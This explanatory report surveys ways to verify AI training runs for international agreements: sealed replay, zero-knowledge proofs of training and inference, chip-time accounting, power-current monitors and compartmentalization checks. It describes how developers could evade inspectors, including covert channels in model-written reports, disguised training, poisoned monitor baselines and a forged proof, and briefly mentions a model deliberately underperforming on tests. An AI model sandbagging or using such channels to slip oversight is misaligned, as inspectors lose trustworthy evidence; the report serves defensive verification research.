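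All this is still an untested design. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to the network taps that would collect evidence in a data center. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, but they haven't tested one either.

### What the result gives away

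Even if a check runs in a perfectly sealed room, its result has to leave the room. A single pass or fail carries at most one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. The weights of Llama 405B take up 6.5 trillion bits, so nobody will steal them through pass-or-fail results.

Short secrets can still leak through pass/fail results. If an inspector can choose the test, a pass might mean "the learning rate is above this value", and ten such answers can narrow a setting down to one of 1,024 possibilities. A tampered machine could also read a secret and encode it in the pattern of segments it fails. With 299 separate results and no limit on failures, the pattern could carry 299 bits, enough for 18 settings of 16 bits each.

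An agreement can greatly reduce the information that inspection results can carry by limiting how many unexplained failures it tolerates. Cankaya proposes a fixed budget for these failures and would treat anyone who exceeds it as suspect. If an inspection allows one unexplained failure, there are only 300 possible outcomes (no failure, or a failure in any one of the 299 segments), which carry about 8 bits.

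| What leaves the room | Roughly the most it could carry |
|---|---|
| One pass or failure for the whole inspection | 1 bit |
| 299 results, with at most one failure | 8 bits |
| 299 results, with any number of failures | 299 bits |
| A 1,000-token report that both sides can reproduce | 100 bits |
| A 1,000-token report in free text | 17,000 bits |
| The distance between each pair of neighboring checkpoints | 320,000 bits |

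The figures for reports matter because an inspector may want an AI model inside the room to read the training data and describe anything suspicious. At about 17 bits per token, a report of a page or two could hide 2 KB of text, enough to describe a valuable training method. The developer can limit this by requiring the model to write the report from a fixed seed, then regenerating it and comparing the two versions. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from earlier research that about 0.1 bits per token would remain, because the comparison has to allow for rounding. Exact replay should remove most of the remainder.

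The total amount of text matters as much as the number of bits hidden in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data center with 200,000 chips answering users at full capacity could hide 40 million bits a second at 0.1 bits per token. At that speed, a developer could smuggle a secret 1 TB model past the inspectors' taps in under three days. The developer could also send data by faking hardware failures that cut off answers after a chosen number of tokens, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

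In the last row of the table, inspectors replay the largest changes as well as a random sample. If the developer discloses all 10,000 distances, a rival could probably work out much of the learning-rate schedule. It would be better to rank the segments inside the sealed room and keep the distances there.

Several other rules would limit what a result can carry:

- Release results at a fixed time. If a machine can choose any second within an hour, the timing alone carries nearly 12 bits.
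- Report whether a model's test score is over the limit, without giving the score.
- Draw segments with randomness from both sides, so that the inspector can't aim at the parts of a run it is curious about.
- Let test programs run the model but not read individual weights, as Baker and colleagues suggest.
- Set a maximum number of tests per run.

Baker and colleagues also note that a developer that knows the tests can predict some of the answers and check that nothing else comes out. For instance, an honest developer expects nearly every replay to pass. If the tests are secret, the developer can't do this and has to rely on strict limits on the tests' output.

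### What happened with nuclear warheads

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector may want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but the radiation from it reveals details of the design. To solve this, they developed the information barrier, a detector and a small computer in a shielded box. The computer compares the measurements with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and turns on a green or a red light. Nobody sees the measurements. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

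Both sides have trouble trusting the box. The country that owns the warhead fears that it secretly stores or transmits the measurements, while the inspectors fear that a hidden switch can turn on the green light whatever the box measures. Either side could settle its doubts by taking the box apart, but the owner won't let the inspectors take away a box that has measured a real warhead. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and choose at random which to use and which to dismantle. This makes tampering risky, but it can't show that nobody has tampered with the box in use.

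A replay cluster is much harder to examine than the information barrier used in a warhead inspection. The barrier can run on a very simple processor, while the cluster may need a thousand H100s, each with 80 billion transistors. A leak would also do more damage, because a checkpoint is the model itself, while radiation measurements only give clues about how to build a bomb. But AI inspectors can use a hash to confirm that the file they are checking is exactly the one the developer committed to, whereas nuclear inspectors have no such test for a warhead.

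Panda argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though the available technology also limited it. If the same is true of AI, a well-designed sealed room might still go unused.

### Could rivals trust the same chip?

Researchers disagree about whether two rival states could ever rely on the same processor. An optimistic article in Lawfare concludes that the United States and China could check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets, using techniques that let one party run agreed code on private data and prove the result to another. If those techniques run on secure chips, both countries have to trust the chips.

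Shavit and Baker et al. think the parties could build that trust, though not easily. Shavit recommends open designs for the part of a chip that checks its software, so that a suspicious state can look for backdoors. Baker et al. would add designing the devices jointly, supervising the factory, scanning finished devices and taking apart a random sample. They expect this to be far more practical for small, purpose-built devices than for AI chips, whose makers put speed first. Scher and Thiergart similarly think a simple secure processor next to each AI chip might be ready within a few years, well before AI chips that are themselves secure.

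Cankaya and colleagues reject a shared AI chip mainly because there is no accepted way to show that a complex chip is free of hidden flaws. Researchers have built a backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors, and such a backdoor is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues also cite a survey of ways to check chip designs and factories, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. An attacker can practice in secret on copies of the equipment and attack only once a method works reliably.

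The two positions differ partly in how much certainty they demand. A party that would cheat only if it expected to stay hidden may be deterred by a fair chance that someone will dismantle the one chip that would expose it. This argument works fairly well for false results, because the inspector can repeat the check, but less well for stolen weights, because exposing the theft doesn't get them back. Developers therefore have good reason to demand more certainty about secrecy than inspectors need about accuracy, which favors paired machines in the developer's own building over a shared cluster elsewhere.

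With paired machines, each side still needs computers it trusts, ideally from separate suppliers so that they don't share the same flaws. The United States and China might manage this, but most other countries would find it difficult because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced chips in 2023, as Shavit notes. A country without its own supply would have to borrow machines from an ally or trust an international body to bring them.

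## Proofs of training that reveal no weights

Replay needs a computer that loads the developer's weights and gives a result the inspector can trust. Sealed clusters and paired machines are attempts to build one. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could do all the work on its own machines and send the inspector only a short file. The inspector would run a program to check the file and learn that the training happened as declared, but nothing about the weights or the data.

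### What the proof states

The developer first publishes commitments to its data D, its starting weights W(0) and its final weights W(T). The proof then shows that the developer knows a D, W(0) and W(T) that match the commitments, and that running the stated procedure on D from W(0) gives W(T).

A proof system for this purpose needs four properties:

- Completeness: an honest developer can always produce a proof that passes.
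- Soundness: a developer with a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.
- Zero knowledge: the inspector learns that the statement is true and nothing more.
- Succinctness: the proof is short, and checking it takes much less work than the training did.

*zkDL* (2023), a proof system for training neural networks, uses cryptographers' standard method to establish the third property. The method is to show that a program with no access to the data or weights, given only the fact that the statement is true, could generate messages that nobody can distinguish from the developer's. The real messages therefore can't contain any secrets that an inspector could extract.

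This protection usually doesn't cover the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the method is often a trade secret, yet it is built into the proof or the checking program, which are both public. However, a developer that has committed to its data can later answer questions about it, such as how many documents contain computer code, and prove each answer correct.

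### One multiplication inside a layer

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each number in a layer's output is a long sum of products, each an input multiplied by a weight. Suppose one of those products is a weight of 1.5 times an input of 1.25.

Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around at 12. The developer therefore splits each number into a whole number and a power of two, which is how the chip stores it anyway. In the 16-bit format common in training, 1.5 is 192 × 2⁻⁷ and 1.25 is 160 × 2⁻⁷. The product is 30,720 × 2⁻¹⁴, or 1.875. To prove this, the developer shows that the hidden numbers satisfy a set of equations, called constraints:

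- 192 × 160 − 30,720 = 0, so the whole numbers multiply correctly.
- −7 + (−7) − (−14) = 0, so the powers of two add up.
- 192 and 160 each lie between 128 and 255, as the format requires.

The last condition takes several steps to prove, because "less than" has no meaning among numbers that wrap around. The developer has to write 192 as eight binary digits, 11000000, prove that each digit b is 0 or 1 by showing that b(b − 1) = 0, and prove that the digits together make 192. It then has to prove that the chip added the product to the running total and rounded the result correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints in all.

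The inspector checks all the constraints together. In simplified form, the developer encodes all the hidden numbers in polynomials, so that two of them are equal only if every constraint holds. The inspector compares those two at one point, picked at random out of 2¹²⁸. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points, so a false statement passes with a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻³³. Random masking keeps the values at that point from revealing anything about the weights.

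Checking a proof takes little compute, but to produce one the developer has to write out every constraint, build the polynomials and commit to them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that one data-center chip can process about a million constraints a second, enough to prove about 11,000 multiplications and their additions. During the Llama run, each H100 did about 200 trillion multiplications and their additions a second. At these speeds, proving each multiplication individually would take about 18 billion times as long as doing it.

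The inspector can check that C = A × B without computing A × B again, by picking a random list of numbers, r, and testing whether A × (B × r) = C × r. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications, and a wrong C almost never passes.

The shortcut requires exact arithmetic. The two sides of the test add the same numbers in different orders, so with ordinary rounding they would differ even when C is correct. Most proof systems avoid this by converting the model to numbers with a fixed number of digits. This makes the arithmetic exact, but the proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one on the chip. That may be acceptable for proofs about a finished model's output. In training, however, small differences grow from step to step, so the proved run would end with different weights from those of the developer's actual model.

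### From a thousand weights to ten million

Garg and colleagues produced the first practical proofs of training in 2023. They used logistic regression, a simple method that weighs its inputs to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Two systems from 2024, Kaizen and ZKAudit, moved on to neural networks that classify images. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compared their costs, running the first system themselves and taking the other figures from the original papers:

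| System | Weights | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparing commitments | 30 seconds | 350 MB |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per training step | 0.13 seconds | 1.6 MB |
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per training step | 0.006 seconds | 9 KB |

By 2024, checking a proof of training took very little computation, but producing one still took a lot. Proving a single training step took 15 minutes for a network with 40,000 times fewer weights than Llama 405B. At that rate, proving the 1.2 million steps of the Llama run would take about 34 years.

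Proving time also depends heavily on the design of the proof and the network. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* reports that *zkDL* needed less than a second per step for another network with 10 million weights, using batches of 64 examples. A more recent system, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds per step for a language model with 13 billion weights, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. However, it covers only a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

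### Proving the result instead of the steps

One way to avoid proving every training step is to prove a property of the finished model. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. The size of the statement they prove doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

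They had a second reason for this approach. A developer that chooses the random seed can try many seeds and keep the one that gives a biased model. A proof of every step would then pass, because the developer did follow the procedure. Proximity to the optimum rules this out, since the optimum is the same for every seed. (Deriving the seed from the data, as Choi and colleagues propose, limits the same trick in another way.)

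The method works for convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl. A standard result shows how to bound a model's distance from the bottom without knowing where the bottom is. If the loss curves upward at a rate of at least μ in every direction, then

‖W − W*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(W)‖ / μ

Here W is the trained model, W* is the optimum and ∇L(W) is the gradient over all the data. For the loss (w − 3)², the curvature is 2. At w = 3.1 the gradient is 0.2, so the optimum is at most 0.2/2 = 0.1 away, and the actual optimum, w = 3, is exactly that far. Calculating the gradient takes one pass through the data, even if training took a thousand.

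This is a fairly strong guarantee for an inspector enforcing a rule about data, because training on a substantially different dataset would usually move the optimum. But an inspector can't use it to check a compute ceiling or a limit on reinforcement learning, because the developer could have used ten times the declared compute, started from a forbidden model or used a banned kind of training and still reached the same optimum. Training a large language model also isn't a convex problem, and nobody knows how to calculate the best set of weights for such a model.

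Liang and colleagues also leave out the training steps, but their system is for language models. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the inspector then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't tune the model to the test. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text. They timed the main operations on made-up inputs and added up the results, but haven't timed a complete proof.

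A proof of a model's test score could help check compliance with a rule that limits scores on capability tests. Without it, someone would have to load the final weights in a sealed room. The proof covers a version of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so an agreement would have to define the score for that version. The agreement would also need protection against a model that deliberately does badly on tests, since the proof only confirms the score.

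### Proofs for challenged steps only

The June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the stronger statement about how the developer trained the model, but proves it only for a sample. It combines commitments, network taps and deterministic training with a new kind of proof. A complete check would go like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its initial weights, a machine-readable specification of one training step and any promises, such as a compute limit.
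2. The developer trains for one step on random examples that the inspector picks from the committed data, and proves that it followed the specification.
3. At every later step, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer, including the layer's input and output. For Llama 405B, with 126 layers, that makes 756 hashes per step.
4. Meanwhile, the inspector's taps hash the traffic between servers, as an outside witness.
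5. The inspector challenges the developer on a random step, naming an intermediate result and 4,605 random entries in it.
6. The developer loads the stored weights for that step, runs it again on its own chips and proves that the entries are correct.

The proof in the last step comes from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that runs another program and proves what the result was. Running a whole training step inside it would be far too slow, so the chips run the step at normal speed and pass the numbers to the virtual machine as unverified hints. The virtual machine checks that each hint belongs to a result the developer hashed during training, then recalculates only the chosen entries. Its constraints reproduce the chips' rounding, so the proof covers the computation the chips actually performed.

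Other constraints connect the pieces. The hash of one layer's output has to equal the hash of the next layer's input, and the new weights have to follow from the old weights and the gradient. Each proof also updates a running total of compute:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ the declared maximum

A developer that goes over its limit can't produce a valid proof for the next step. For promises about the kind of data, the developer instead proves how a public classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, labels a random sample of the committed examples.

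The inspector never receives the weights and sees only a hash of the specification, so the model's design stays secret too, although someone could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size. The researchers expect the final proof to be about 200 KB, however many smaller proofs it combines.

They estimate that the developer's overhead would be 2 to 10 percent for a $100 million run the size of Llama 405B's. Most of this comes from deterministic training, and the hashing adds 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The overhead would be higher for a model whose layers are split across chips, as Llama's were.

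That range leaves out the proofs, which they expect to cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget. By their own figures, that would cover few complete steps. Checking samples from every layer of one step takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. At a million constraints per second per chip, this takes 7,200 chip-hours, or about $27,000 at the Llama run's cost per chip-hour. The step itself took 22 chip-hours and cost around $80.

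| What the inspector challenges | Cost of 299 proofs | Share of a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of a step | $66,000 | 0.07% |
| Every layer of a step | $8.2 million | 8% |

A budget of $1 million would pay for only about 36 complete steps. If 1 percent of the steps in a run were false, 36 random steps would have a 30 percent chance of including a false one. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mostly on challenges to single layers. But a developer that secretly swaps the batch and computes everything afterwards honestly would pass a challenge to a layer in the middle of the network, so each challenge should also include the link between the committed data and the first layer, which costs little to check.

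The constraint count is for a step that processes 2,048 tokens. Meta's batches held up to 16 million tokens, or about 7,800 such portions, so inspectors would have to sample from these portions too, or the proof would take far more computation.

### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification. That would mean mid-2029, if work on all the missing parts goes well. They have measured the cost of deterministic training on a model with 7 billion weights, but the proving costs and the results for large models are projections. They list thirteen unsolved problems:

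| Area | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut for matrix multiplication with rounding; fewer constraints per multiplication; a proof of the backward pass, which computes the gradient |
| Deterministic training | A faster deterministic routine for attention; exact descriptions of how each type of chip rounds |
| Witnesses | An open tap fast enough for training traffic; a fixed format that links traffic to the computation; a witness inside each server; a way to tell chip errors from cheating |
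| Other training | Sparse models; reinforcement learning; several sites |
| Software | A converter from ordinary training code to the specification |

They consider the proof of the backward pass the riskiest. Nobody has produced one for a complete language model using the chip's own arithmetic, and their modest target is a model with a million weights whose proved gradient matches the chip's exactly. If they hit a fundamental obstacle here, they would have to redesign the whole scheme. The shortcut for matrices would save the most computation, since it could reduce the amount needed for proofs by a factor of 10 to 100.

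Chip errors could cause false accusations. The researchers expect 100 to 1,000 unnoticed errors in a run of this size. If an honest developer reruns an affected step, the results won't match the hashes, so it can't prove the step. If 1,000 of the 1.2 million steps were affected, 299 random challenges would include at least one of them about 22 percent of the time. A flaw in the converter would be less serious, because it would make honest developers fail but wouldn't help dishonest ones pass.

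### Why one estimate is 10 percent and another 500,000 times

In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000 times the original computation. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. A year later, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues described their estimate of 2 to 10 percent as roughly five orders of magnitude lower. That comparison overstates the progress because the two figures measure different things.

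The higher figure covers proving the training. The lower figure covers the work the developer must do during training so that someone can request proofs later, but not the work of producing those proofs.

The new design also proves much less. A matrix with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, a typical size for a result inside a layer of Llama, has 33.5 million entries. The virtual machine checks 4,605 of them, which reduces the work by a factor of about 7,300. Replacing general-purpose instructions with constraints designed for the chip's arithmetic reduces it by another factor of 11. Together, these changes make the proof take about 80,000 times less computation than running everything inside the virtual machine, and nearly all of that reduction comes from sampling. The inspector reduces the work further by challenging only a few of the steps.

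A proof of the whole run would expose a single wrong number, whereas a sampled proof can miss small changes. If the inspector challenges a matrix, 4,605 samples would almost certainly expose a developer that falsified 1 percent of its entries, but would have only a 0.014 percent chance of exposing one that altered a single entry. Sampling is enough to check a compute ceiling, because a large undeclared run involves a great many false numbers. It offers little protection against a small edit that plants a backdoor.

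The proposal does show that states don't need a proof of every operation. Replay already relies on random samples, and proving only those samples reduces the computation from an impossible amount to one that a developer might accept.

### What FlashProve proves

The largest working system so far, FlashProve, covers inference, the use of a finished model to produce text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the system in November. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. A provider commits to a model's weights and attaches a proof to each reply, so a user can confirm that the model produced it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

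The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a sparse model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the main figures are:

| | |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Chip time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |
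| Size of proof for a 1,024-token request | 19 MB |
| Time to check it on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Time to commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds. Researchers at the AViD workshop in May had expected such fast proofs, though perhaps not so soon. *AViD Workshop 2026* called real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible "in coming years".

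An overhead of 70 to 95 times is still far too high to prove every reply, but an inspector could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proofs of inference could also show that the model a company serves to customers is the one that passed inspection, which training checks do not show. In reinforcement learning, they could show that the declared weights produced a particular score for a rollout, without anyone else loading those weights.

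A proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, April 2026) describes how the security company used bugs in Google's code to produce a valid-looking proof of a better result than Google's, without any scientific breakthrough. Google has since fixed the bugs. The FlashProve team wrote its main security guarantees as computer-checked proofs and built a slow reference checker that follows them. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that its paper, formal proofs and running code describe the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand. Anthropic itself calls the work "intermediate progress".

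### What would have to change to reach training

Inference uses only the forward pass, in which the model turns an input into an output. A training step also needs the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the optimizer, which updates every weight using square roots and divisions. The proof would have to cover all of these operations and use the same rounding as the chips.

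Training also changes the weights at every step, whereas FlashProve can use one commitment for millions of requests because the model stays the same. Making a new 39-minute commitment for each of the 1.2 million steps in the Llama run would take one machine 89 years. The developer could instead commit only to the weights before and after each challenged step, which would take about 16 days for 299 steps. It would then have to prove that these commitments match the hashes it published during training.

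If someone solved these problems without slowing the proofs, proving a sample of the training steps would cost a reasonable amount. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve proves about 3.7 trillion of the model's operations each second, roughly a hundredth of the speed at which Meta's chips trained Llama. Proving the entire run at that rate would cost over $10 billion. Proving 299 random steps in full, without sampling entries inside them, would cost about $2.5 million, slightly less than the $3 million for replaying 299 segments of 120 steps. Proving those steps would catch a developer that falsified 1 percent of the run as reliably as replaying the segments would, but it would be less likely to find a few isolated changes.

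## What replay leaves unchecked and whether an agreement should rely on it

When a developer passes a replay check, the inspector knows that the sampled segments lead from one declared checkpoint to the next. If tests for false records also find none, the inspector can be fairly confident that the declared run happened as described. But the developer chose which run to declare, and it may have trained another model on chips the inspector doesn't know about, or on known chips that were supposedly doing other work. It may also have changed the declared model after the last checkpoint.

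### Hidden chips and later changes

Replay gives no information about chips that inspectors haven't found. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips with built-in compliance checks, would combine a network of such chips with separate evidence that no large runs take place outside it. The study points out that nobody can release a secretly trained model without revealing the training, and that companies may not want to spend huge sums on a model they can't sell. This offers some reassurance about commercial chatbots, but much less about a military model or one that does AI research inside the company that trained it, because neither of those has to be released. To find hidden projects, states would probably have to rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, which Amodo expects to work alongside any technical system.

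Later changes to a model are hard to catch because they take little computing. Training Llama 405B on another 10 billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 405 billion × 10 billion), which a thousand H100s could do in 17 hours. An inspector can compare the hash of the weights in use with the hash of the final declared checkpoint, but first has to know which weights the chips are running. Proofs of inference such as Anthropic's FlashProve could establish this for a sample of replies. Chips with built-in checks could also prevent anyone from moving an approved model out of a group of monitored machines for more training, but no such system exists yet.

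### Making the chip time add up

Inspectors can look for hidden work on known chips by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer might prove that it never trained a model above a FLOP limit. The developer provides verified records of every job in its data centers, then shows that none of the jobs contributed to training such a model and that together they account for the data centers' full capacity. The records must also cover idle chips, since a chip that is supposedly switched off could be training.

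Written as a sum, the part that matters is what remains:

unexplained chip time = (number of chips × days) − verified work − verified idle time

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s. Over 90 days, they provide 9 million chip-days.

| Declared use | Chip-days | Share | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run the size of Llama 405B's | 1.1 million | 12% | Replay random segments |
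| Smaller runs and experiments | 1.5 million | 17% | Replay a sample, chosen in proportion to chip time |
| Answering users | 5.4 million | 60% | Rerun or prove a sample of replies |
| Idle or under repair | 0.63 million | 7% | Measure electricity use |
| Unexplained | 0.37 million | 4% | – |

At the speed Meta's chips reached, 370,000 chip-days are enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a third of the Llama run or 40 times the training compute of GPT-3. The missing time is too short to hide a run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but if the agreement sets the limit at 10²⁵, it is long enough to hide a banned run and the developer would need to account for it.

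The same unexplained percentage represents more computation on a larger fleet. With a million chips, 4 percent would be enough for 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so larger developers would have to account for their chips more precisely. Inspectors also have to add up unexplained time across periods, because a developer can stop a hidden run and resume it from a checkpoint. A developer that left 4 percent unexplained in four successive periods could finish training a model larger than Llama 405B.

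A developer can also try to pad the declared work. It might claim that answering users took 5.4 million chip-days when efficient software needed only 4.9 million, and use the other 0.5 million for undeclared training. Inspectors can estimate training time well by replaying steps on the same type of chip, but the time needed to answer users is harder to check because it depends on how many requests arrive at once. The developer could also declare a run it had finished months earlier as current work, which would free the chips for something else. The accounting therefore depends on commitments made during training and on independent evidence from sources such as network taps.

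*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out how AI companies could account for their computing. Each company would keep a database of every job, with its owner, type of chip, hours used and, for research, the code and data. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. An outside auditor would check the totals, which the company might publish every two weeks.

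Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would pressure companies to cheat. They worry most about attacks such as using chips outside the company's own accounts and labeling capability research as something else. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all chip time, the developer in the example could still hide half a Llama run.

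That may be good enough for their proposal to limit the share of computing that goes into making models more capable. In their illustration, this share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and a 6 percent error wouldn't obscure that change. But an error of that size is too large for a ban on individual large runs, at least for a developer with this many chips.

Accounting could matter less if the results of hidden work couldn't leave the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want to hash everything that enters or leaves, so that an inspector can later ask the developer to explain any of it. A developer might still train a forbidden model but would have trouble getting the weights out.

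### Measuring what the other chips do

In the example, two-thirds of the chip time supposedly goes to answering users or sitting idle. Replaying training can't confirm this, but electrical measurements might. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours as it switched between idling, answering requests and training. The recording used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the current without touching the circuit.

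Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work only (idling and answering requests). The model raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles either of these, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it also detected all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between training and declared requests, half of them within three seconds.

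These are strong results for a cheap sensor that doesn't need the operator's cooperation, but they are still a long way from a working inspection. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, the roughly 67,000 chips that aren't training at any moment in the example would set off about 7,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips changing at the same time, as happens in a large training run.

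A more serious weakness is the recording from which the monitor learns what permitted work looks like. An omission from the recording is easy to notice. When the recording included no idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training without raising any alarm on honest work. Inspectors would therefore want to choose the recorded jobs themselves and check the answers.

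Measuring the current also can't show whether a chip that is openly training is working on the declared model. Replay and current measurements would cover different rows of the table.

### The case for checking inference first

Checking that chips don't train at all may be easier than checking how they train. Some people therefore want to build the tools for a pause first.

The best-known version is Plan A, which AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. According to *Executive summary*, an outside summary of the plan, countries first declare their computing infrastructure. They then pause all new training runs, probably with inference-only verification, and resume training after long negotiations. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines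 this verification as establishing that monitored chips run only permitted models. Inspectors could recompute a sample of outputs or ask for zero-knowledge proofs, and they would also need a way to account for undeclared computing.

There are good technical reasons to start here. An approved model's weights don't change, so the developer can commit to them once and doesn't have to store thousands of checkpoints. Checking each reply takes little computation. A sensor like Kimpson's is more useful when all training is forbidden, because inspectors don't have to determine which training run triggered the alarm.

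*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David in Somerville, 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, observes that the technical tools aren't ready. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably require states to shut data centers down at first and rely on inspectors and satellites. Inference checks would let the data centers reopen for ordinary users, which would make a pause much cheaper.

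Lui doesn't dispute that this work is useful and accepts that verifying training is arguably harder, but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. Inference-only tools support a pause, whereas training verification would allow some training to continue under agreed limits.

How much this matters depends on what governments and companies are willing to sign. Amodei wrote on November 30 that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If something closer to Amodei's position prevails, an inspector equipped only to verify a pause would be of little use. Plan A would also need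 training verification eventually, because its pause is temporary. Waiting until the pause begins to develop verification methods could make the pause longer than intended.

Reinforcement learning blurs the line between inference and training. In INTELLECT-2, updating the weights took only about 18 percent of the computation. A developer could generate rollouts on monitored chips, where they would look like ordinary replies, and update the weights on hidden chips. Requiring monitored chips to run only approved weights limits this, because they can't load the updated model and their rollouts soon become out of date. This requirement doesn't stop a developer from training a different model on large amounts of text from an approved one.

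The inference-first approach isn't ready for use either. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, based on about a week's investigation, discusses quick measures such as unplugging the cables between racks, limiting bandwidth, regularly erasing the chips' memory and recomputing a sample of outputs. Its author knew of no prototype that met the necessary thresholds and considered it an open question whether a rapid version is feasible.

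### Showing that no frontier training took place

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a way to rule out frontier training without opening confidential records. The method relies on compartmentalization, a property that ordinary inference has but frontier training lacks.

Suppose a user's request to Llama 405B and the model's reply come to 10,000 tokens. Anyone with the model's fixed weights and code can reproduce the reply using about 40 KB of text and 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The work of reproducing replies therefore divides into small, independent pieces. A trained model, by contrast, depends on everything that happened during training. To reproduce Llama's final checkpoint from its starting weights, the developer would need about 1.6 billion times as much text and nearly 5 billion times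 as much arithmetic.

An inspector could pick outputs at random and require the developer to reproduce each one from files the developer fixed in advance, with strict limits on extra input and computing. The inspector would only need to compare hashes. A cheating developer could try to cut its training into pieces as small as a reply, but each step has to start from the weights and optimizer state left by the previous step. Those take up 5.7 TB and aren't among the fixed files, so they would count as extra input, and they are over 100 million times larger than the 40 KB request.

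The paper argues that a data center couldn't pass the check while doing a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to fool it. If that's right, the check is a better way to verify a pause than asking inspectors to read programs and decide which ones are training. It still needs testing against determined attackers, because new methods could reduce how much information training has to carry from one step to the next.

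The compartmentalization check can't verify permitted training, because an honest training run would fail it too. An agreement that allowed some training could confine it to a few declared sites, where inspectors would use replay, and require all other data centers to pass the compartmentalization check. This seems sensible, since the most intrusive inspections would affect only a small part of the world's computing.

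### Which agreements need replay

| What the agreement allows | What inspectors have to establish | Is training replay needed? |
|---|---|---|
| No new frontier training | Known chips only run approved models, and there are no large hidden clusters | No |
| A limited share of computing for AI research | How the company divides its chip time | For spot checks of declared jobs |
| Training runs below a compute ceiling | The size of each run, where it started, and what the other chips did | Usually |
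| Training with certain data or methods only | What happened inside each run | Yes, or a proof that can replace it |

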